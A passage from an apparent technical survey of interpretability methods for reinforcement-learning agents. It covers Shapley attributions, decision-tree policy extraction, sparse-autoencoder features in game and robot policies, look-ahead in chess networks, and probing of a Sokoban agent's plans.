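| Velocity | −0.5 | −0.116 | 0 | −0.084 |
| Angle | 0.3 | 0.693 | −0.149 | 0.528 |
| Angular velocity | −1 | −0.462 | 0 | −0.300 |
| Total | | 0.231 | −0.152 | 0.231 |

With the upright baseline, the two methods agree on the sign of every input's attribution and on the total, but they differ by about a third on the most important input. So a correct total is evidently only weak evidence that the individual attributions are correct.

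### Inputs that vary together

An unknown input can be removed by setting it to zero. A common alternative is to fill it in from recordings of the agent's play, and the result then depends on how the method treats correlations.

Suppose the recordings contain just two states, equally often, both with a centred and motionless cart. In one, the pole leans right and swings back ($\theta = 0.3$, $\omega = -1$). The other is its mirror image ($\theta = -0.3$, $\omega = 1$). The marginal method draws the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, so when only the angle of 0.3 is known, half of the draws have an angular velocity of 1. In those draws, the pole leans right and is falling further right, a state the policy never got into, and $p$ is 0.993. The resulting Shapley values for the first state are 0.362 for the angle and −0.131 for the angular velocity.

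The conditional method uses only recorded states that match the known inputs. An angle of 0.3 then implies an angular velocity of −1, and vice versa, so either input alone gives $p = 0.731$. Each input therefore gets an attribution of 0.116. The attribution for angular velocity has changed sign, although the policy and the state are the same.

Combining input values from different recordings can produce a physically impossible state. For example, some controllers receive an angle as its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. Taking the sine from a recording at 90° and the cosine from one at 0° gives (1, 1), which corresponds to no angle. Integrated gradients has the same problem, because the straight line it follows between those two recordings passes through (0.5, 0.5).

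Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method because the network's response to an undefined state can't be interpreted. The usual objection is that this method can credit an input the network doesn't use if it is correlated with one the network does use. They reply that networks tend to use every input to some degree, so irrelevant inputs are rare. Even if that is true, the pole example is still a problem, because there an input with a considerable effect gets credit of the wrong sign. A conditional Shapley value measures what an input reveals about the action, much as a linear probe measures what an activation reveals about a property. Learning how the network uses the input still requires changing it, preferably to another value that could occur.

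### An action, a value estimate and actual performance

The calculations so far have explained the probability of an action. Researchers have also applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimate, hoping to learn which inputs help it perform well. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that this explains the estimate, not the agent's performance.

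One example is a small grid in which the best action is always to go north. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so the agent can expect a total of 8 from either of the two squares further from the goal and 9 from either of the two nearer ones. With no inputs known, the prediction is the average, 8.5. Knowing the vertical coordinate of a further square lowers the prediction to 8, so the coordinate is assigned a contribution of −0.5. The agent would go north and collect 8 with or without the coordinate, so this contribution reflects a change in the prediction but not in the agent's performance.

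An input can also matter to an agent's choice of move without affecting its value estimate. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every position and no square gets any credit. Yet if the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent must respond to them to avoid losing.

To explain performance, Beechey and colleagues define $g(C)$ as the reward the agent would actually collect if it observed only the inputs in $C$ in the state under study and all inputs in every other state. In the state under study, it chooses each action with the average probability that its original policy gives that action across states with the same values for $C$. Under this definition, the vertical coordinate in the grid now gets zero credit, and the opponent's marks in noughts and crosses get some.

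An input can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its performance. In the 2025 work, a car turns right at a junction because of a road sign, but both roads to its destination are equally long, so the sign has no effect on the reward. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, so the sign there affects both the car's behaviour and its reward.

Performance attributions need careful interpretation because they describe hypothetical agents that lack some of the real agent's information. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the passenger's destination before the pickup reduced performance, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location becomes more likely to drive to the destination first. The real agent always knows both, so it does not make this mistake.

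### More inputs and continuous states

Computing Shapley values exactly requires an average over many states for every subset of the inputs. Four inputs have 16 subsets, but 36 have almost 69 billion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) avoided this computation by training one network to estimate $g(C)$ and another to estimate the Shapley values directly. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight inputs, where the estimates could be compared with exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, in about as many updates as with 24 inputs.

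Nobody can compute the exact answers for the larger game, and convergence shows only that the second network has learned to match the first. One example looked sensible because the agent's recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, received most of the credit, and the empty rows of the board received almost none.

The games in these tests have discrete states. For a robot with continuous joint angles, hardly any two recorded states share an input value, so a conditional average needs a model of which states occur together. Beechey and Şimşek call this a key challenge. The 2025 theory covers policies with continuous actions, such as the force on a cart, by explaining the average action instead of a probability. But Beechey and colleagues give no worked example, because estimating the necessary averages was beyond the scope of their work.

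### Replacing the network with a decision tree

An attribution explains one output in one state. To describe the whole policy, one can train a simpler model to imitate the network and read that model instead. A decision tree suits named inputs well. Each branching point compares one input with a threshold, for example whether the angle is above 0.02, and each path ends in an action.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network's policy. It first trains a tree on states recorded from the network's play, each labelled with the network's action. Because a small mistake may soon take the tree into states that the network never visited, VIPER then lets the tree play, labels the states it reaches with the actions the network would have chosen, adds them to the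 data and trains a new tree. It repeats this for many rounds and keeps the best tree.

This much comes from an older algorithm, DAGGER, which treats all states as equally important. VIPER gives each state $s$ the weight

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the network's value estimate and $Q(s,a)$ its Q-value for action $a$. The weight is thus the cost of the worst possible action. If the pole is almost upright, pushing the wrong way might reduce the expected reward from 100 to 99, which gives a weight of 1. If the pole is about to fall, the same mistake might reduce it to 20, for a weight of 80. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state would appear 80 times as often as the first, and the tree has a strong incentive to get it right.

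The weighting made the trees much smaller. To reach the maximum score of 21 in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (branching points and endpoints together) and DAGGER 7,967. Bastani and colleagues judged how well a tree replaced its network by comparing their rewards:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while the cart moves right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
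| A simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

There is a good reason to use reward instead of the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. In one constructed environment, a policy that agrees with the network in every state but one earns nothing, while another that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly as much as the network. For someone who wants to understand the network, however, this example also shows that a high reward is no evidence that the tree agrees with it.

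The pole-balancing tree has three nodes, one for a comparison and two for actions, so it uses only one of the four inputs. The network may combine all four, as the made-up policy above does, but the tree's perfect score does not show whether the network does so. In Atari Pong, the network received images, while the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. The tree therefore does not show how the network finds the ball.

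In rare cases, the tree may even behave differently from the original network. When Bastani and colleagues checked the simplified Pong tree with a program that searches for violations of a logical rule, they found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The network did not have this fault, although it may have had others. They repaired the tree by adding one node and then proved that it never loses.

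They wanted a controller that they could verify. The tree can replace the network for that purpose, so how the network worked hardly matters. Reading the tree as an explanation of the network requires more evidence. One could take states that the tree treats identically, vary the inputs that the tree ignores, and check whether the network's action changes.

Another limitation is the size of the trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind an action in a VIPER tree, but can't carry out the computations of a deep one. Some of this size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance. But a small tree may be unable to perform the task well. According to *Iterative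 Bounding MDPs* (2021), trees perform badly when they can't approximate the expert policy well. A plain tree also has no memory, so a recurrent policy needs a different surrogate, such as a finite-state machine.

### Features in an agent that reads symbols

A sparse autoencoder looks for features inside the network itself, without a surrogate. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which object, and the agent learns only whether each move succeeds. In this version there are two possible rules, both based on shape:

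| Shape | Correct bucket under rule 1 | Correct bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of symbols and can combine information from different places in it. The sequence lists each object's coordinates, shape, colour and size, followed by the agent's move and the result, for up to eight past moves and the current board. It doesn't state which rule applies, so the agent has to guess on its first move. Because the two rules differ for every shape, the result of that move shows which one is correct. In the recorded games, the agent tries rule 2 first and switches if the environment rejects the move.

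Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from the points where the agent chooses an object and a bucket. They added a term to the usual objective so that the features also had to predict the agent's preferences among its possible outputs. They then compared the features with eight concepts, one for each of the four shapes and four buckets the agent might choose.

A feature's precision for a concept is how often the concept is present in decisions where the feature is active. For each concept, Tan and colleagues collected all features with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured their coverage (recall), which is how often at least one of them was active in decisions where the concept was present. Average coverage over 10,000 held-out activation samples was 78.5% for shapes and 100% for buckets.

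These figures look better than they are, because a group of features can be less precise than any of its members. Suppose two features are each active in 100 decisions and correct in 80. If they share the 80 correct decisions but make different errors, the group is active in 120 decisions and correct in 80, or 67%. Tan and colleagues also report this group precision, which was 72.2% for shapes and only 51.3% for buckets. If the agent uses all four buckets about equally often, each bucket is the right one in about a quarter of decisions, but a typical bucket group must be active in roughly half of all decisions to cover every case.

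All eight concepts describe the action the agent is about to take. The training objective rewarded features that predict the agent's outputs, so it is unsurprising that the study found these concepts. The study did not score the hidden rule, which is the interesting abstract quantity here.

Some individual features come closer to it. One is active at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the agent testing one of the two rules before it has any evidence. Another is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2, which consistently succeeds, as expected once the agent has identified rule 1.

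To interpret these features, Tan and colleagues looked at the 64 decisions in which each was most active. Selecting examples works better here than with image patches because every example comes with a named action, its place in the episode and its result. The success rate across these examples suggests that the first feature involves a guess. But the same examples would also fit a feature that tracks only the first move and the choice of a circle for bucket 1, without representing uncertainty. One could test this by giving the agent a history in which an earlier result has already confirmed rule 2, and checking whether the feature is still active when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1.

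Tan and colleagues report no interventions on the features, and they describe their evidence from the recorded games as qualitative. It is therefore unknown whether the agent's switch after a rejected move depends on any of the features they found. Suppressing the features associated with rule 1 just after a rejection would test this directly. If the switch depends on them, the agent should keep using the buckets of rule 2 even though its first move has failed.

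## Relations between objects and anticipated events

Suppose an agent plays a game in which a key opens only doors of its own colour. One unit in its network has an activation of 1 when the key and the door on the screen have the same colour, and 0 otherwise. If most matching pairs in the agent's recorded play are red, most of the frames that activate the unit will show a red key and a red door. Those frames alone don't show whether the unit responds to matching colours, red keys or red doors.

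A contrast set of four frames can separate these readings. The frames combine a red or blue key with a red or blue door and are identical in every other respect. With $f(rb)$ for the unit's activation on a red key and a blue door, and so on, the quantity to compute is

$$C = f(rr) + f(bb) - f(rb) - f(br)$$

A unit that only adds up facts about single objects has $f = g(\text{key}) + d(\text{door})$ for some functions $g$ and $d$. In $C$, each of $g(r)$, $g(b)$, $d(r)$ and $d(b)$ is then added once and subtracted once, so $C = 0$ for any $g$ and $d$, whereas $C = 2$ for the relation.

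| What the unit tracks | Red key, red door | Blue key, blue door | Red key, blue door | Blue key, red door | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of red objects | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red key together with red door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same colour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A nonzero $C$ rules out a sum but does not establish the relation, as the fourth row shows, so one has to look at all four activations. Even the pattern in the last row has other explanations. The unit may respond only to two memorised pairs, which a test with a green key and a green door would reveal. It may also respond to how few colours are on the screen, and then recolouring an unrelated object should change the unit's activation.

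These tests concern what the unit responds to. To test whether the agent uses the unit, one could copy its activation from the frame with the red key and red door into a run with a red key and a blue door, and see whether the agent heads for the blue door, which it can't open.

### Attention between keys and locks

In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Box-World, a game much like this example. The agent moves around a room of 12 by 12 pixels. A loose key is a single coloured pixel, and a box is two adjacent pixels, one for its lock and one for its content. A key opens locks of its own colour. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains the gem the agent has to collect. Each key works only once, so opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable.

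The agent's first layers turn the image into a grid of vectors, and the network treats each position in the grid as an object. It then applies self-attention, in which every object collects information from the others. For each object $i$, the network computes a query $q_i$, a vector $k_i$ for other objects' queries to match, and a vector $v_i$ with the content to pass on. Object $i$ receives

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

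where $d$ is the length of the vectors $k_j$. With three objects whose scaled matches are 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, so nearly everything comes from the first. The network has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned vectors. Because each weight belongs to a pair of objects, a map of the weights can display a relation, which a heat map over the image cannot.

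In one attention head, the weights for each key were mostly on the locks it could open, and in another they were mostly on the agent. But a key and its lock have the same colour, so a head that only compared colours would also have linked them. Zambaldi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with an arbitrary code for each kind of object, so that a key and its lock no longer looked alike. The weights still linked keys to the locks they opened, and locks to their keys.

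The agent also solved levels unlike those it was trained on. In training it had never needed to open more than four boxes, yet it solved over 88% of levels that required six, eight or ten. An agent with ordinary convolutional layers in place of attention solved 5% of the six-box levels and none of the longer ones. On levels that required key and lock pairs that had never led to the gem in training, the agent with attention solved 97% and the convolutional agent 13%. However, these pairs had appeared in training on branches leading to dead ends, so the agent may have learned what the keys opened while learning to avoid them.

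The comparison between the two agents shows that attention helps, but not that the agent uses the particular weights on the map to choose its boxes. A weight gives only the amount of information that one object receives from another, while the content of that information depends on $v_j$. Neither the maps nor the transfer tests involve changing the weights, so they do not establish whether the agent uses the link between key and lock. This could be tested by setting the weight for that link to zero and checking whether the agent then opens the wrong box.

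### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess players have names for many relations, such as a threat, which depends on the attacking piece, its target and the squares between them. Older versions of the chess program Stockfish contain handwritten formulas that score concepts like threats or king safety, so researchers can use these formulas to label any number of positions automatically.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict chess concepts from AlphaZero's neural network. The probes predicted many of the concepts accurately, although AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The concepts became predictable at around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

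A probe for threats might succeed by detecting something simpler that often accompanies them, such as which side is ahead. Testing it on pairs of positions where moving one piece removes the threat but changes little else would help rule this out. McGrath and colleagues also studied how AlphaZero's play changed during training, but concepts and skills can develop together without depending on each other. Probing does not intervene on the network, so it does not establish that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves.

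Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without starting from a list of human concepts, because such a list can't contain an idea that humans lack. They looked for sparse linear directions, using complex positions that they selected with the help of AlphaZero's training history. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and a comparison of human games with AlphaZero's suggested it was new.

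There are no words for such concepts, so the researchers turned each one into a set of puzzles. Four of the world's best grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions and afterwards did better on positions that involved the same concepts. This method still relies on examples, but it uses very skilled viewers and tests them on new positions instead of asking for a label.

The grandmasters also saw lines of play from AlphaZero's search that followed from the concept. They may have learned from these lines rather than from an idea common to the puzzles, and four players are a small sample. Teaching a concept to another agent shows that it is useful for playing chess, but testing whether AlphaZero relies on it would require changing the concept's direction in AlphaZero's own network.

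### Labels for events that have not happened yet

The current frame shows whether a key matches a door, but not whether the agent is about to open the door. For example, two agents could be in identical scenes, each holding a key, with a door to the left and a coin to the right. If one agent's policy takes it to the door and the other's takes it to the coin, the scene alone isn't enough to tell which agent is about to open the door, so the label has to come from the rest of the episode.

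Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define such labels precisely. Let $g(s, a)$ be 1 if the event happens when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. With a horizon of $L$ steps, the label at step $t$ is

$$y_t = \max_{1 \le k \le L} g(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

If $L = 3$ and the agent opens the door at step 7, then steps 4, 5 and 6 get the label 1 and all others get 0. When the policy or the environment is random, the same state may get different labels in different episodes, so the aim is to predict a probability.

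A probe can easily predict these labels without detecting any anticipation in the network. An agent that holds the right key and stands next to a door will nearly always open it, so a probe can score well just by decoding the agent's position. Chung and colleagues therefore compared each result with that of a predictor given only the current state and action.

The experiments used four agents in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. MuZero and Thinker learn a world model and use it to plan explicitly. DRC has no world model, but plays better when it has more time to compute. IMPALA is an ordinary agent that shows no sign of planning. In one task, the predictor had to predict the agent's next five actions. In the other, it had to predict whether the agent would step on a particular tile, which was empty and differed from other empty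 tiles only in being blue, within five steps.

For MuZero, the predictor also received the line of play that the agent's search had visited most often. With this input, it got all five actions right in 87% of cases, up from 40%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately with the actions and not at all with the blue tile. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents may ignore the tile because it does not affect the reward. They also note that the moderate gain could arise because the activations contain a plan or because they describe the current state in a form that is easier to learn from. Later work looked for future moves in the hidden state of DRC agents.

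Researchers can also predict an agent's behaviour without reading its internals, by running it in a learned simulator and recording what it does. Chung and colleagues found that this worked very well for DRC and IMPALA, even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. However, the method depends on the simulator. When they used a smaller world model, made the environment random or hid part of the state, its predictions generally suffered more than those based on internal computations. All these results concern prediction, as the experiments did not change an agent's internal state to see whether its later actions changed too.

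### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, intervened on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. They used the network without the search that normally accompanies it. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. It processes a position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. It learned to do this from the results of an earlier version's search.

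If Leela looks ahead, it should represent moves it will make later. Chess puzzles supply the labels, because each has one winning first move and an annotated best continuation. Leela might not play that continuation, so the researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solves. They also dropped those that a weaker network solves, since these probably don't require looking ahead. This left about 22,500 puzzles. The annotation numbers both players' moves, so the first and third moves are Leela's and the second is the opponent's.

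For each puzzle, a program generated slightly altered positions, for example with one piece missing, and kept one that greatly changed Leela's output but hardly changed the weaker network's. The original and altered positions form a contrast set, and the difference between them should matter mainly to a player who sees further ahead. The researchers then ran Leela on the original position and replaced one square's vector in one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered position.

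In layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a reduction of this size would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, where a large effect is unsurprising.

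One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The Box-World maps need this kind of test. A probe also identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

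The interventions confirm that Leela uses information stored at the third move's square. It is less certain that this information is about a future move. In a puzzle, the current position determines the best continuation, so unlike the two agents with the key, two puzzles cannot share a position and have different futures. A vector that represents "a rook on this square would give checkmate" could produce the same results, and it describes a relation between pieces already on the board. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela considers the consequences of the third move. In puzzles with longer continuations, they stopped the attention heads that follow the movements of the piece in question from carrying information out of the third move's square. This reduced the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

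Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes still found the seventh move's square more often than in a random network, but with low accuracy. The results depended strongly on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the square of the first move, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In puzzles whose first three moves all went to different squares, no single head mattered much. Such captures occurred in 83% of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected, compared with 47% before filtering, so their averages probably overstate how much Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

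Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the third move's square in one line of play often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is stronger evidence of look-ahead than a drop in performance alone, because if Leela looks ahead, the first move of the other line in particular should become more likely. Cruz still concludes that the experiments can't show whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

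The network may look ahead correctly and still not play the move its look-ahead favours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a move from every layer of Leela by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and applying the usual output stage. They found 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. When they repeated the look-ahead experiments on these "forgotten" puzzles, the third move's square was still unusually important, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

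Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. To see whether later layers prefer safety, Sandmann and colleagues computed how much a concept $c$, such as the safety of Leela's king, would change on average under the move probabilities $\pi_\ell$ of layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\Delta c_m$ is the change that move $m$ causes, as measured by the handwritten formulas of Stockfish 8 (2016). If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 and 30% to one that reduces it by 20, the result is $7 - 6 = 1$. Late layers did favour safer moves. The researchers then shifted the activations in layer 13 to reduce the final policy's preference for countering the opponent's threats. After this shift, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

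The shift recovers solutions that the network had already found, and on a general set of puzzles it also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain may come from more aggressive play, which puzzles reward. However, shifts in random directions had much smaller effects, so the preference for safety probably does contribute to the failures. Zeroing the attention weight in layer 12 lowered the right move's probability even in forgotten puzzles, so the look-ahead information did affect the output, but anyone who relied on it to predict Leela's move would have been wrong.

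### Events and failures in robot rollouts

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Two of them, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, learned mainly from demonstrations rather than reward, but they pose the same problem of finding features for events. Studies from 2026 use sparse autoencoders to obtain candidate features and recorded rollouts to label them.

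In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated household tasks and trained classifiers to predict each run's final success or failure from the policy's recent activations. A prediction is of little use if the robot can no longer recover, so they also restored saved simulator states and let the policy continue from each several times to estimate its chance of success. They defined the point of no return as the step after which this estimate stays at or below 10%.

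Before the point of no return, predictions from the sparse features reached an AUROC of 0.71 and those from the raw activations 0.65, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. At a threshold that caught 88% of failures in time, 64% of successful attempts also set off the alarm. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 14% of successful attempts but caught only 33% of failures in time.

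Some of this predictive power may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove and in 80% of its attempts to put a book in a caddy, so a feature that only identified the task would help predict success. Comparing successes and failures within one task would avoid this problem.

Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. Rogers and colleagues noticed that its activation was high when the robot was almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move, so the feature may indicate that the robot is already stuck rather than about to fail. They also had a vision-language model describe what happened as such features became active, and tested the descriptions on new clips. The descriptions fitted better than shuffled ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.58. All this evidence is associative, and the researchers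 offer the patterns only as candidates for causal explanations.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) labelled events without using the network's activations. An algorithm approximated the path of the robot's gripper with straight lines, using as few points as possible while staying within a fixed error. These points tend to mark moments such as a grasp or a release. The researchers grouped similar moments across rollouts and looked for features whose activation jumped, dropped or briefly peaked around them. This method misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping. The window around each event also includes steps before and after it, so a high-scoring feature may respond to the event as it happens rather than anticipate it.

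They then set high-scoring features to zero, one at a time, while the robot was acting. They subtracted only the chosen feature's contribution from the activation, so that whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture stayed intact. This reduced OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. Zeroing features that were simply very active around events reduced it by 4.2 percentage points, and zeroing random features did not reduce it. OpenVLA evidently uses the features that change at events. But the drop was almost the same on tasks other than the one a feature had been selected for, so many of these features are probably used for movement in general.

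The same test on $\pi_{0.5}$ was much less informative. Removing single features from the part of the network that processes images and language had little effect. In the part that produces movements, removing almost any high-scoring feature brought the success rate close to zero, even when the feature had been selected for its average activity rather than its response to events. The test therefore confirms that the policy needs these features, but does not support interpreting them as event features.

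*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* measured mainly whether the robot still succeeded after the intervention. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested more specific predictions in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, including current states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was nearly always true when the feature was active, and if the feature was active in enough of the cases where the concept was true. They accepted the name only if it met the same standard on new episodes, with a precision of at least 0.9. On OpenVLA, neither individual neurons nor features from an untrained copy of the network received any names.

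The decisions concern movements that the policy is about to output, so they involve only very short-term anticipation. The advantage is that researchers can test a feature's name by forcing the feature to be strongly active and checking whether the named movement follows. In simulation, this moved OpenVLA's arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, while forcing other features or random activation directions had little effect.

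In $\pi_{0.5}$, forcing a feature named for movement in the positive $x$ direction moved the arm along the $x$ axis but in the negative direction, reducing the share of positive-$x$ steps from 0.36 to 0.06. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct, because every direction that predicts this decision in $\pi_{0.5}$, including those found by ordinary probes, has the same reversed effect. The name does describe when the feature is active, but anyone who relied on it to steer the robot would have sent the arm the wrong way.

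Named features can also help distinguish between explanations for the same behavior. If the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the policy may have located the bowl incorrectly or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is inactive, this suggests the second explanation. Ahmed and colleagues used a language model to turn records of such features into short diagnoses. It identified the type of failure correctly for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same records. They attribute this to the list of concepts, which covered too few task stages to distinguish the failures.

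## How a recurrent network stores and builds a plan in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues tried to predict the next moves of four agents, including DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). DRC's activations helped with this only moderately, but two other studies from 2025 have identified much of what its hidden state contains.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square by walking into it, unless a wall or another box is in the way. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box on a target, 10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step.

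The agent can use its memory to continue unfinished computation, because what the network has worked out about the level by one move is still available at the next. It doesn't need the memory to keep track of anything hidden, since the whole board is always visible.

### A hidden state laid out like the board

Guez and colleagues introduced DRC in 2019. It builds on the LSTM, a common recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory takes in, keeps and passes on. DRC uses a ConvLSTM, whose memory is a grid instead of a single vector. This agent's grid has one position for each square of the board, and each position holds 32 numbers. Each of the 32, taken across all positions, forms a channel, as in the CoinRun network, so every channel is a map of the board. The network updates all positions with the same small filters, or kernels, which combine the old values at a position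 with those of its eight neighbours.

The agent has three such layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. Each run is a tick. With $F$ for one tick, the update from one move to the next is

$$h_t = F\big(o_t, F(o_t, F(o_t, h_{t-1}))\big)$$

Each kernel carries information only one square, so facts about distant squares have to spread step by step through nine layer updates per move. The one shortcut is that every layer also receives the average and maximum of each of its channels over the whole board.

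DRC is model-free, meaning it has no explicit world model, and nothing in its design requires it to plan. Yet it behaves as if it does. Guez and colleagues found that it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move. A 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that it often pauses before acting even when it isn't forced to. These observations don't settle whether the network plans, because learned rules of thumb that benefit from extra computation could produce the same behaviour.

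### Labelling squares by what happens on them later

Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually require an explicit world model, such as the one MuZero searches. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, whatever the method, and lets them influence what it does.

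To look for plans, they first guessed what form a plan might take in this network. They chose two concepts, each of which labels every square with one of four directions, or with "never" if the event in question won't happen. The first is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Like the event labels in the previous section, these labels come from what happens in the rest of the episode.

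A linear probe was then trained to predict a square's label from the agent's memory at that square alone. The probe has 32 inputs and five labels, so it has only 160 weights and little capacity to work out a route by itself. Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with other levels. They also trained probes that received a 3 × 3 patch of squares, and control probes that received the raw observation instead of the memory. In this study, the observation is a symbolic 8 × 8 × 7 array, in which each square has a 1 for its current state, such as "wall" or "box on target", and zeros for the other six possible states.

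Most squares carry the label "never", so plain accuracy would flatter a probe that always gave this answer. The study instead uses the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Averaging the published scores over the five labels gives these values:

| Input to the probe | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at one square, layers 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.93, 0.87 |
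| Raw observation at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Memory in a 3 × 3 patch, layers 1, 2 and 3 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 |
| Raw observation in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The raw observation is a weak baseline, because one square, or even nine, doesn't give enough information to tell whether a box will cross it. But the comparison shows that the agent's memory at a square contains information the network must have gathered from elsewhere on the board. Probes fitted to early training checkpoints did worse, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the scores. The wider patch also helped the memory probes much less than the control probes, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for a square mostly at the matching position.

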